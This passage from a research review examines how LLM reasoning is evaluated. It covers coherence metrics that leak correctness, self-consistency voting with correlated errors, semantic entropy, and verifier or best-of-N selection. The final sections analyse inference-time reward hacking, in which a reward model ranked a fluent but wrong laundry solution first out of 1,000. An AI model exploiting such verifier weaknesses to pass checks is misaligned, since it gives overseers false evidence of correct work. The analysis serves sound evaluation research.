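| Preconditions | Coherent | 80 and 60 come from the two previous lines |
| Contradictions between neighbours | Coherent | No line denies the one before it |
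| Logic translation with error tags | Not coherent | False Rule: the two groups overlap |
| Rubric mark for coherence | Probably 4 or 5 | The lines follow in order, without a jump |
| Embedding similarity | High | The lines share most of their words |

The tagger's result differs from the others because it compares the solution with a fact in the question that the solution never uses, that 20% of the students like both. The precondition check can find the source of everything in the chain, but it can't detect what the chain left out. Adding the question to the entailment model's input could change that method's verdict too, since 140 is inconsistent with the stated overlap. A researcher who reports only "an entailment-based coherence metric" therefore omits whether the input included the question, which can decide the result.

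If the last line were "80 + 60 − 40 = 100", the answer would be right and the contradiction check would still pass, but the precondition check would fail because no line explains the 40. The tagger might report a missing step. It should do so for another example in its instructions, where a solution gives the correct price of an acorn without showing the division.

### What the trace-coherence study measured

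*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly reward the content of the reasoning steps. Samineni and colleagues used their tags to study how this training affects the steps. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and compared its solutions before and after training.

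On problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, about 85% of the trained model's solutions were coherent, compared with 0% of the untrained model's. On problems that both versions got right, the trained model also did better, reaching up to 96%. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning "enhances local coherence without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions".

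However, the metric cannot support that conclusion, because it counts every solution with a wrong answer as incoherent, and only solutions with right answers are checked for errors. The untrained model got every problem in the first group wrong, so it would have scored 0% there even if its solutions had been perfectly coherent. Coherence can be compared fairly only on the problems that both versions solved, and those include no wrong answers. The study therefore has no counted cases of a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

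Tagging the wrong answers too would not solve the problem. The tagger's instructions allow an empty list only for a completely correct response. In a grade-school word problem, a solution that reads the question correctly, uses the right operations, calculates accurately and leaves nothing out must reach the right answer, so a wrong answer should always get at least one tag. The triangle solution that ends in 27.9 would get False Premise, and the basketball solution gets False Rule. Samineni and colleagues use "coherence" to mean something close to what the previous section called step correctness.

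When the model makes several attempts at a problem, the metric also favours whichever version is right more often, because one error-free solution among the correct attempts is enough to pass. If each correct attempt independently had a 60% chance of being error-free, a model with one correct attempt would pass 60% of the time and a model with four would pass about 97% of the time, even though their correct attempts are equally good. This bias does not affect the results for single attempts.

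The tags are also unreliable. Samineni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on solutions that people had labelled, 25 for each type of error and 100 without errors, and report an accuracy of 57.8%. A tagger that never found an error would be right on half of these solutions. But 57.8% of 200 is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average over the five categories, in which case that tagger would score 20%. They note that GPT-4o often missed format errors, which matter little for coherence. Even so, with a tagger this weak, the true rate could be quite different from "about 85%". A current model would probably tag more accurately, but its tags would still measure correctness.

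After training, most of this small model's right answers came with solutions in which GPT-4o found no error. This is consistent with the results of the mechanical checks in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*.

### How coherence relates to correctness

Studies that do score wrong solutions find that many of them are coherent. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) labeled each step in existing collections of graded solutions for relevance and coherence. Most correct solutions met both criteria, but a substantial portion of the incorrect ones met one or both. Still, when a solution to a grade-school problem contained at least one invalid step, it was more than twice as likely to reach the right final answer if every step was relevant and coherent. One possible reason is that an error in an otherwise orderly solution is easier to repair or may not affect the result.

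Şenol and colleagues found no such link with their contradiction score. They tested seven models on four benchmarks and found no statistically significant correlation between average coherence and average accuracy across the 28 model-benchmark pairs. With 28 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. We can also infer little about individual chains from the averages, because coherent chains could be right more often within each model even if the models with the most coherent chains were not the most accurate.

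*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,346 recorded spoken solutions from people with 450 written chains from 15 openly available models. Both sets cover the same 30 problems, which required no special expertise. GPT-4.1 rated how clearly each solution maintained logical coherence, from 0 for absent to 2 for present, and Li and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length. People averaged 1.81 when their answers were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. Models averaged 1.94 when right and 0.18 lower when wrong. On this measure, the models' wrong chains were about as coherent as people's correct solutions.

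Part of the contrast may come from how people fail. The published averages imply that about 62% of the human solutions were wrong, against roughly a fifth of the model chains. Some participants said they were not good at this type of problem, and a person who gives up after a few sentences has little chance to show coherent reasoning. Speech is also less orderly than writing. Neither point explains why the models' right and wrong chains seem so similar in coherence, but the rater was a language model and may have scored fluent prose too generously. Other features distinguished right chains from wrong ones better. For example, the share of the reasoning that verified individual steps was 71% lower in wrong model chains than in right ones.

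Langner and colleagues obtained a similar separation by changing the style of the text. They had a model rewrite about 22,600 Polish reasoning chains in several ways while keeping the questions and final answers. One version used childlike language and replaced details and calculations with vague filler. For a sample of 1,000 examples per version, one prompt split the chains into steps and a second had a large Qwen3 model judge each step on the four criteria. Two of the versions show the contrast:

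| | Coherence | Validity | Similarity of neighbouring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childlike version | 91.4% | 65.8% | 0.861 |
| Lengthened version | 98.5% | 95.2% | 0.856 |

The gap in validity is about four times the gap in coherence. A vague step may fail for lack of detail without being false, so the childlike chains are not all coherent errors. The similarity scores, computed on the full datasets, all fell between 0.856 and 0.881. They were slightly higher for the childlike version, even though its validity was much lower. There is therefore little reason to use embedding similarity as a test of coherence, let alone of correctness.

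*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes features of how settled a chain sounds as "weak but useful symptoms" of trouble, which fits the evidence. Its detector combines these features with a comparison of several chains for the same question. There is reason to be suspicious of an incoherent chain, but coherence alone is poor evidence that an answer is right.

### When a coherence score already contains correctness

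Estimating how often coherent chains are wrong requires a coherence score that does not depend on correctness. The most serious error in designing such a score is to lower it because a chain contains a false fact or reaches a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes 100 chains, 60 with right answers and 40 with wrong ones, and an accurate test rates 50 of the first group and 30 of the second as coherent. Coherence is only slightly more common among chains with right answers (83%) than among those with wrong ones (75%). If a judge with access to the answers marks half of the 30 coherent chains with wrong answers as incoherent because of those answers, the count falls to 15 and the rate to 38%. Coherence then appears to predict correctness well, but only because the judge used correctness to score it.

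*Filtered Reasoning Score* proposes a way to rank models by the quality of their reasoning. Nine openly available models each wrote 16 chains for every problem in six benchmarks. A program ranked each model's chains by confidence, computed from the probabilities of the least likely tokens, and kept the top 10%. GPT-4o-mini then marked a sample of these from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality. The final score is the average of the four marks, rescaled to 0–100.

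The ranking differs greatly from the ranking by accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy, at 73.5%, but came seventh on the new score. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was eighth by accuracy and second on the new score. Some of the low marks clearly concern form. Phi-4-Reasoning correctly divided 249 pages by three days to get 83, but then filled about 8,600 characters with repeated statements that it would produce its final answer. The judge gave this chain 5 for factuality and 1 for coherence. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so the chain was also among the model's most confident. Choosing Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident chain usually gave worse reasoning than choosing one at random.

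These findings are useful for judging whether confidence selects good reasoning, but the score can't be used to count chains that are coherent but wrong. Two of its four parts include correctness, since the judge deducts for wrong calculations under utility and for false statements under factuality. The separate coherence mark doesn't include correctness, but the judge was also given the correct answer, so a wrong final answer could easily make a transition look less natural.

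The published scores are consistent with this kind of leakage but don't prove it. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, coherence, faithfulness and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. The judge may have scored one overall impression three times. Because these are correlations between averages, they could also arise if weaker models are worse in all three respects. The paper also points out that on arithmetic problems, an error that breaks the link with the question usually makes the reasoning internally inconsistent too.

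Comparison with human annotators doesn't settle the matter. Ten annotators marked 500 samples, and 78% of the judge's marks were within one point of theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.73. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gave 3 would be within it for every human mark from 2 to 4. The figures also combine all four criteria, so there is no separate result for coherence. The annotators, like the judge, saw the correct answer, so any bias it caused could affect both and raise their agreement.

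The evaluator must therefore hide the reference answer, but a capable judge may still solve the problem itself and mark the chain on whether its answer is correct. The evaluator should instruct the judge to accept each premise for the sake of argument and to ignore whether the conclusion is true. To test whether it complies, the evaluator can take a few correct chains and make two altered copies of each. The first has a false premise carried consistently through to the end, as in the triangle solution that reaches 27.9, and the second has the original steps shuffled. The first copy should receive about the same coherence mark as the original, and the second a clearly lower one. If the first copy's mark also drops, correctness is affecting the score, and the evaluator should fix the prompt or change the judge before counting any coherent errors.

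## Agreement among samples as a sign of correctness

A coherence score describes a single chain. If a model answers the same question many times, agreement among the answers is another kind of evidence. Self-consistency uses this agreement by returning the most common answer, whose share of the votes often serves as an estimate of confidence. Agreement is good evidence if many separate lines of reasoning lead to the truth, but samples also agree when the model makes the same mistake every time.

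### When agreement raises the probability of truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witness reports. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), asked when agreement among reports makes their content more likely to be true. Agreement has this effect only if each report has some credibility of its own and the reports are at least partly independent. Even then, no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true.

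Bayes' rule shows why both conditions matter. If a witness is *r* times as likely to make a report when it is true as when it is false, the report multiplies the odds of truth by *r*. Starting from even odds, one report with *r* = 3 gives a probability of 75%, and two independent reports give 90%. If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at 75%. If *r* = 1, the odds stay the same however many witnesses agree.

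Agreement can be strong evidence even when each sample is usually wrong, as long as the errors are spread over many different answers. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and a model gives the right one 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 99. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.01 and on some wrong answer with probability 0.008, so an answer that both give is right about 55% of the time. Now suppose half of the errors come from one tempting misreading, like the misread triangle that leads to 27.9. Two samples then agree on a wrong answer with probability of about 0.2, and a shared answer is right only about 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sample, so agreement is evidence against the answer.

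### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Samples drawn with different random seeds are not independent in the sense this argument needs, because they come from one model and one prompt, and anything misleading in the question affects them all. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical report, represents this with a shared factor that sets each vote's chance of being right. For repeated samples, that factor is mainly the question. The correlation ρ between two votes is the variance of that chance across questions, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall accuracy of a single vote.

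Correlation limits how much extra votes can add. The share of correct votes among *n* correlated votes varies as much as it would among

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 64 samples and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 64 / 19.9, or about 3.2. More samples barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, and accuracy needs a separate calculation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right 80% of the time on three quarters of them and 20% of the time on the rest. A single sample is then right 65% of the time overall, and the correlation is about 0.3. A large vote raises accuracy to at most 75%, because on the remaining quarter of the questions extra votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. The winner gets about 80% of the votes on both kinds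 of question, so the level of agreement does not show which answers are wrong. Aksu proves for two-way votes in general that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

The problem also arises when several copies of a model, or several related models, debate before voting. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "confabulation consensus" when agents with shared biases outvote a correct minority.

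### Semantic entropy and the collision index

To compute semantic entropy, the detector from Farquhar and colleagues, a program groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. It is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread out. The calculation needs no reference answer, so a system can use it as a warning while it is answering questions.

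The collision index measures how concentrated the errors are, so it requires knowing which answers are wrong. It is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random coincide. If a question has *n* wrong samples and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If four of six wrong samples are identical and the other two each differ from all the rest, the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If the other two matched each other, the index would be 14/30, or about 0.47.

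Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice. If four of the six wrong answers are the same and the other two differ from them and from each other, the repeated wrong answer wins the vote by four to two. If all six wrong answers are different, the collision index is zero and the right answer wins with two votes. The model is right only a quarter of the time in both cases. Semantic entropy is 1.75 bits in the first case and 2.75 bits in the second, so here the lower entropy goes with the wrong result.

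Whether agreement helps on a particular question also depends on the collision index *C*. If each sample is right with probability *p*, an answer that two samples share is right with probability *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*C*). This is greater than *p* only if *C* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 25% of the time, the limit is one third. If its collision index is 0.4, a shared answer is right about 22% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample. Agreement can still be informative across a whole benchmark, because samples tend to agree more often on easy questions.

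### The same model with reasoning on and off

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in training data, training method and size, so comparing the two cannot isolate what reasoning does to errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an openly available model family with a setting that turns the long reasoning chain on or off without changing the weights. The study, a single-author preprint from September 2026, compares the two modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters and includes four other models for context. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, which gives 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

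MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has questions on many subjects with ten options each. In the table, a problem counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its usable samples are right.

| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on / off | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning on / off |
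|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 / 0.379 | 3.4% / 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 / 0.297 | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 / 0.141 | 17.0% / 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 / 0.096 | 13.9% / 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 / 0.218 | 6.0% / 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 / 0.163 | 4.8% / 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 / 0.650 | 33.9% / 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 / 0.609 | 27.3% / 38.8% |
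| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 / 0.601 | 15.0% / 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 / 0.590 | 11.4% / 18.6% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on, by a median of 0.133. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But both model sizes answered the same problems, so the comparisons aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that probability implies.

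The two modes also fail on different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off, and the 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124, though the 95% intervals for six of the nine include zero.

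Mistakes in the answer keys could produce part of the same pattern. If a key is wrong, a strong model will repeatedly give the correct answer, and the grader will count it as a repeated error. This matters most on MATH-500, where the matched comparisons rest on about 20 problems at each size. Althoubi also counts fewer distinct answers with reasoning on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, there were 339 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. But part of that drop comes from higher accuracy, since only about 4% of the samples were wrong with reasoning on, compared with 16% with it off, which left fewer wrong answers that could differ.

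Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but the effect hardly shows in overall accuracy. Althoubi explains that the distribution of errors can matter only on problems where most samples are wrong, because a correct majority wins the vote regardless. With reasoning on, these problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6% of the total, averaged over the ten comparisons. Some had no right sample, so no vote could have recovered the answer. Where a minority of samples were right, turning reasoning on lowered the rate at which voting recovered the right answer from 13.0% to 6.7% for the 8B model and from 20.1% to 14.9% for the 32B model. Reasoning thus seems to make voting less likely to succeed when most samples are wrong, but it also makes such problems rarer.

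These effects balance only approximately. On MATH-500, replacing a single sample with an eight-sample vote removed 25.0% of the errors for the four configurations with reasoning and 24.9% for the four without. The averages are this close partly by luck, since the figures for individual models range from 17% to 32%. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16.3% of the errors with reasoning and 9.1% without. The lower recovery rate with reasoning is also uncertain (*p* = 0.10 across the eight configurations), because the reasoning models left so few problems on which to measure it.

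Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, on all eight configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may help a little, but the average gain on MATH-500 was only 0.15 percentage points.

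Agreement was still useful for ranking answers by reliability. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 for the 8B model with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. Over the other four benchmarks together, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869.

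A score that predicts correctness has a lower maximum AUROC on multiple-choice questions, because it can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions, where guessing gives 25%. If every answer was either reliably correct or a uniform guess, 18.1% were reliably correct, and 53% of the right answers were lucky guesses. Even the best possible score would then have an AUROC of only about 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is poor, but less so compared with 0.735 than with 1.

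Althoubi released the grades and answers for every sample, so other researchers can check much of this work. Of the 16 predictions written down before the relevant analyses, 11 held. But nobody has replicated the study yet, and because it used eight samples per problem, it gives little information about votes among more samples.

### High agreement on wrong answers

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the extreme case in which every sample is wrong in the same way. According to Althoubi, the study drew fifteen samples per question and found that semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For errors repeated in every sample, the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Such errors have almost no entropy by definition, whereas some right answers come with a few samples that differ, so a detector that treats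 low entropy as a sign of correctness ranks the errors above those right answers. The AUROC does not indicate how often users will encounter such errors, but Tan and colleagues found that they were no rarer in larger models.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) suggests that high agreement on wrong answers can be common when the questions are hard. Bahuguna sampled two small models, neither trained for reasoning, 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

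Both results are possible because voting amplifies the model's most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples cuts its chance of success from 30% to almost nothing. If the right answer is instead the most common, at 50%, the vote raises the chance of success to almost 100%. The share of questions on which voting hurts is therefore close to the share on which the model's most common answer is wrong. When a 64-sample vote is right on little more than a third of the questions, that share must be large.

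More worryingly, the answers with the highest agreement were right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would give 25%. Bahuguna leaves the cause open. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but this explanation fits poorly because neither of Bahuguna's models had reasoning training.

Bahuguna also tested using agreement to decide when to stop sampling. The rule was to draw eight samples, accept their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise take a 64-sample vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, it matched the accuracy of the full vote to within 0.1 percentage points while using 63% of the samples. Agreement therefore reduced computation, but it did not identify the questions on which voting would do harm. The probability that the model gave to its chosen option was somewhat higher for right answers when Bahuguna pooled all the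 questions, but it did not distinguish right from wrong samples of the same question. Weighted voting needs to distinguish samples of the same question, which may be why it gained so little in Althoubi's tests.

Samples may also agree on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the model favours an option for its position. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this by shuffling the options, and Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Ding also found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is uncertain because the samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. Althoubi argues that position cannot explain the rise in collisions on multiple-choice questions, since the weights and options were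 the same in both modes. But the model picks its letter after a long chain in one mode and a much shorter text in the other, so its preference for a position might change, which could be tested by shuffling the options.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers would appear if every sample were an independent draw from the model's fixed preferences on that question. For five openly available models, nearly all of it would. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, the share was 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The result for the five models is expected, because samples with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 probably reflects differences between the students' runs, and letting preferences vary from run to run more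 than accounted for it. The samples therefore share a preference for a particular wrong answer to a particular question, and drawing more of them cannot remove it.

### Agreement within one chain

Some systems save computation by interrupting a single chain of reasoning at intervals to ask for the current answer, then stopping once several answers agree. These answers are far from independent, since each comes from a longer portion of the same text. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 such stopping rules on two models and three mathematics benchmarks. They had set limits on lost accuracy and targets for saved computation in advance, and no rule met both.

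On MATH-500, when three replies in a row first agreed without a hedging word such as "wait", their answer was right 50.5% of the time. The same chains were right 90.7% of the time when they ran to the end. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it arrived at the correct answer, 46.

The model often kept repeating an answer it had not settled on. When Mo and colleagues worded the request in two ways at the same point in a chain, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% in the final third. Stricter stopping rules helped, but a rule that required twelve matching replies, which saved 32% of the tokens, still stopped 216 times on an answer that the chain later abandoned. Stopping prevented the chain from correcting a wrong answer in 155 of these cases and preserved a right answer in only 16.

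### The "hot mess" dispute

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict Althoubi's finding. The researchers asked whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They split a model's error into bias, the error of its average response, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It measures inconsistency between samples, not whether the steps of one chain fit together.

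One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Models often reason for longer on hard questions, so the study also compared samples for the same question. Reasoning chains longer than the median for that question were more inconsistent than shorter ones, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

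Part of the conflict with Althoubi comes from the measures. Hägele and colleagues report similar results with several definitions of error, and for squared error the relation to the collision index is simple. Suppose each sample names one answer, is right with probability *p*, and has collision index *C* when wrong. The expected error is 2(1 − *p*) and the variance is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²*C*. Dividing the second by the first gives

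variance share = (1 + *p* − (1 − *p*)*C*) / 2.

The variance share falls when wrong answers coincide more often, but it rises with accuracy. For a question with the average GPQA Diamond figures for Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on raises *p* from 0.508 to 0.629 and *C* from 0.650 to 0.771, and the variance share rises from 0.59 to 0.67. Wrong answers coincide more often, but inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the error because the model is wrong less often.

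This does not explain the comparison within questions, where accuracy was about the same. The results there probably differ because Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared chains that happened to be long or short. A chain may run long because an early approach failed, and different failed approaches can end in different answers. Some questions may also allow only one or two plausible answers after a short derivation but several after a long one, in which case the scatter would come from the question.

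When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result is closer to Althoubi's. Pushing a model past its natural stopping point may have the opposite effect. Althoubi reports that Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, found that this spread the answers out and lowered accuracy. These explanations are untested, but Althoubi's released records contain the answer and length of every sample, so researchers could compute both measures on the same data.

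Critics have mostly objected to what the paper concludes about future AI. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a model with a tiny error made up almost entirely of variance would count as highly incoherent. The formula above has the same property, since the share approaches 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. A high share therefore doesn't show that a system is ineffective or unable to pursue a goal. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, but accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that inconsistency rises with task length. Someone replying from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

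Hägele and colleagues averaged the outputs of several o4-mini samples on GPQA and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, while bias did not change. Voting over many samples likewise removes mainly the errors that differ from sample to sample. The wrong answers that remain are the ones the model gives most often, and they often come with high agreement.

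## How selection by a verifier changes the errors that remain

Unlike a vote, a verifier can select a right answer that appears in only a few samples. The remaining errors are the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their number depends on how often the model is right, how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and how many candidates the model writes.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

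The simplest system of this kind draws one answer after another and returns the first that the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is right, *a* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is its false acceptance rate. Each draw gives an accepted right answer with probability *pa* and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The system throws away everything else and tries again, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

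*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 4.5% of all samples and accepted wrong ones 9.5%, so only 32% of accepted answers are right. The verifier is nine times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, but the model produces nineteen times as many wrong answers. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to accept only 4.7% of wrong answers, and for nine in ten to be right, only about 0.5%.

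Drawing more samples leaves the 32% unchanged, but it greatly increases the number of problems that get an answer:

| Samples allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% |
| 8 | 22.5% | 47.6% | 29.9% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 67.3% | 0.8% |

The system gives no answer to most problems with one sample, but with 32 samples it answers 99% of all problems, and about two-thirds of its answers are wrong.

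This calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. If they aren't, the share of accepted answers that are right falls as sampling continues. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 5%, and 32% of the answers accepted on the first draw are right. But if the system keeps drawing until every problem has an accepted answer, half of the answers are right in the first group and none in the second, so 25% are right overall.

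Differences in difficulty also explain why stopping early can help. In this example, suppose that accepting a wrong answer does 0.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The solvable problems mostly get their answers in the first few draws, so later acceptances come increasingly from the unsolvable ones, and after eight draws another does more harm than good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in experiments on programming problems whose unit tests left many possible inputs unchecked. The best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that false positives (wrong programs that passed the tests) were a bigger problem for weaker models. They concluded that no amount of sampling would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

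*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, which seems to contradict the previous finding. Both findings can hold, because a strong model also writes fewer wrong answers. If a weak model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of its right answers (*a*) and 10% of its wrong ones (*b*), then 69% of its accepted answers are right. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and *b* rises to 30%, with *a* unchanged, then 92% of its accepted answers are right. Assuming that *b* was still 10% would give an estimate of 97%. The paper therefore recommends measuring the verifier's error rates again whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

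*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges can raise the false acceptance rate when the judges miss the same errors. A majority vote among them then amplifies the shared mistake, as a vote among samples does.

### Why the surviving errors may look coherent

The false acceptance rate is an average over different kinds of wrong answers. Suppose that 40% of a model's wrong answers pass a coherence test, and that the verifier accepts 20% of these but only 3.3% of the others. Its false acceptance rate is then 10%, as before, but the coherent share of the errors rises from 40% before selection to 80% after it, even though selection doesn't change any of the chains.

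This inference assumes that the verifier prefers coherent chains. A direct check would apply the same coherence test to the wrong answers before and after selection. The experiments in the rest of this section provide only indirect evidence.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example of the kind of error that such a preference would let through. The verifier was a reward model, which gives a response a single score intended to reflect its quality. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Raymond does 200 pounds and David does 100, so the answer is 100. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, wrote a numbered solution that used *x* for David's amount and correctly found that it was 100. The solution then stated that Raymond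 did half as much as Sarah but calculated half of *x*, which gave 50 pounds for Raymond and a difference of 50. The reward model ranked this solution first out of 1,000.

The solution reads smoothly and explains every step, so it would pass a lenient coherence test. A stricter test would catch the switch from Sarah to David, because the text itself defines *x*. At least in this case, selection by this reward model evidently favoured orderly presentation more than consistency between the steps.

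### When more candidates make best-of-N worse

Unlike sampling until acceptance, best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so its selection becomes more extreme as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate out of a thousand is often one that the verifier has overrated.

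They distinguish the proxy reward, which is the verifier's score, from the true reward, which is the quality the score is supposed to measure. Their definition of **inference-time reward hacking** covers any selection method in which increasing a setting, such as N, raises the average proxy reward and moves the outputs further from what the model normally writes. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the true reward is lower than at that value while the proxy reward keeps rising. The largest such value is the hacking threshold. Under this definition, the model doesn't have to adapt to the verifier or be trained against it, because picking from a large enough pool can produce the effect.

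A small calculation shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Rank all of the model's possible answers by the verifier's score and let *u* be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of *n* random answers has position *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so if *r*(*u*) is the chance that an answer at that position is right, the accuracy of best-of-N is

∫ *r*(*u*) *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*, taken from 0 to 1.

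Suppose *r*(*u*), the probability that an answer at quantile *u* of the verifier's ranking is right, equals *u* over the lower 95% of the ranking, so higher-scored answers there are more likely to be right. In the top 5%, only 20% of answers are right, because the verifier gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer. A single sample is then right 46% of the time. The best of five is right 66% of the time, but accuracy falls to 51% with 16 candidates and 23% with 64. It falls because the selected answer comes from the top 5% of the ranking more often as candidates are added, rising from 23% of the time with five candidates to 96% with 64.

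Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the true reward varies with the verifier's score. A verifier whose top-ranked answers really are the best therefore causes no decline. This result is narrower than the paper's description of reward hacking as inevitable.

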